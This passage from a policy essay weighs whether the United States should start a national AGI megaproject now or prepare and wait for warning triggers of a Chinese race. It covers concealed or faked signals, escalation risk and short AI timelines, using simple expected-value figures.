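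China could try to avoid setting off the triggers by hiding the signs. If waiting cuts M to 20, the warning system has to catch at least 65 per cent of races for waiting to beat building now. If China could lower the detection rate to 50 per cent by scattering its chips and moving researchers quietly, waiting would be worth only 2.8. Congress could keep some triggers secret and choose others that are hard to avoid. A Chinese laboratory can easily tell its researchers to stop publishing, but it can't take a tenth of the country's chips from other customers without those customers noticing.

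A rival might also fake the signs. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile force, hoping that Americans would see they were far behind and give up. Instead, the United States built more missiles. A Chinese government that boasted about AGI to impress its own citizens could set off an American project by accident. American contractors who wanted the project would also have a motive to see signs that weren't there. Both risks are good reasons for a trigger to start a vote rather than the project itself, and to depend on what China has done rather than what it has said.

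However, a vote takes time. In the Intelligence Rising games, governments were usually slow and reacted to events rather than anticipating them. Congress could shorten the delay by approving in advance a budget that it would release only after the vote.

### Would the preparations provoke China anyway?

*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that what one country considers reasonable hedging looks like aggression to another. If an American law listed the conditions for an AGI race, Chinese officials might well conclude that Washington had already decided to race.

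Among preparations, the objection is strongest against secret military ones, but it is even stronger against building at once. In the earlier example, building had a 40 per cent chance of provoking a race that did 50 units of harm. Building now is therefore worth −8, while preparing and waiting six months for the warning is worth about +2 if the preparations cost half a unit. That gain would disappear if the preparations had more than about a 7 per cent chance of provoking the same race by themselves. Better locks and new power stations probably stay under this fairly low limit, but options that let the army take over data centres might not.

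If the law that sets the triggers also listed the conditions under which the United States would hold back, such as inspections or a limit on both countries' largest training runs, China would know how to avoid setting off the project. China could still doubt that Congress would keep its promise, particularly after an election.

### What if AI is moving too fast to wait?

People who expect AGI within a year or so will say that there is no time to commit in stages, and they are right that a warning might come too late. If AI research sped up suddenly inside a Chinese laboratory, the intelligence agencies might notice only afterwards, and the United States could lose the race while Congress was preparing to vote.

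But a shortage of time is also a reason not to build the megaproject now, because an unprepared merger would take more than a year to produce benefits. With preparation, it could produce them in about six months, so people who expect AGI soonest have the strongest reason to prepare before merging.

The case for committing now is strongest if AGI is perhaps two or three years away, China could hide a race well, and the chance of a real race is already clearly above break-even. Someone who puts that chance below break-even should wait even if AGI is close, because fast progress in AI doesn't by itself make it more likely that China is racing.
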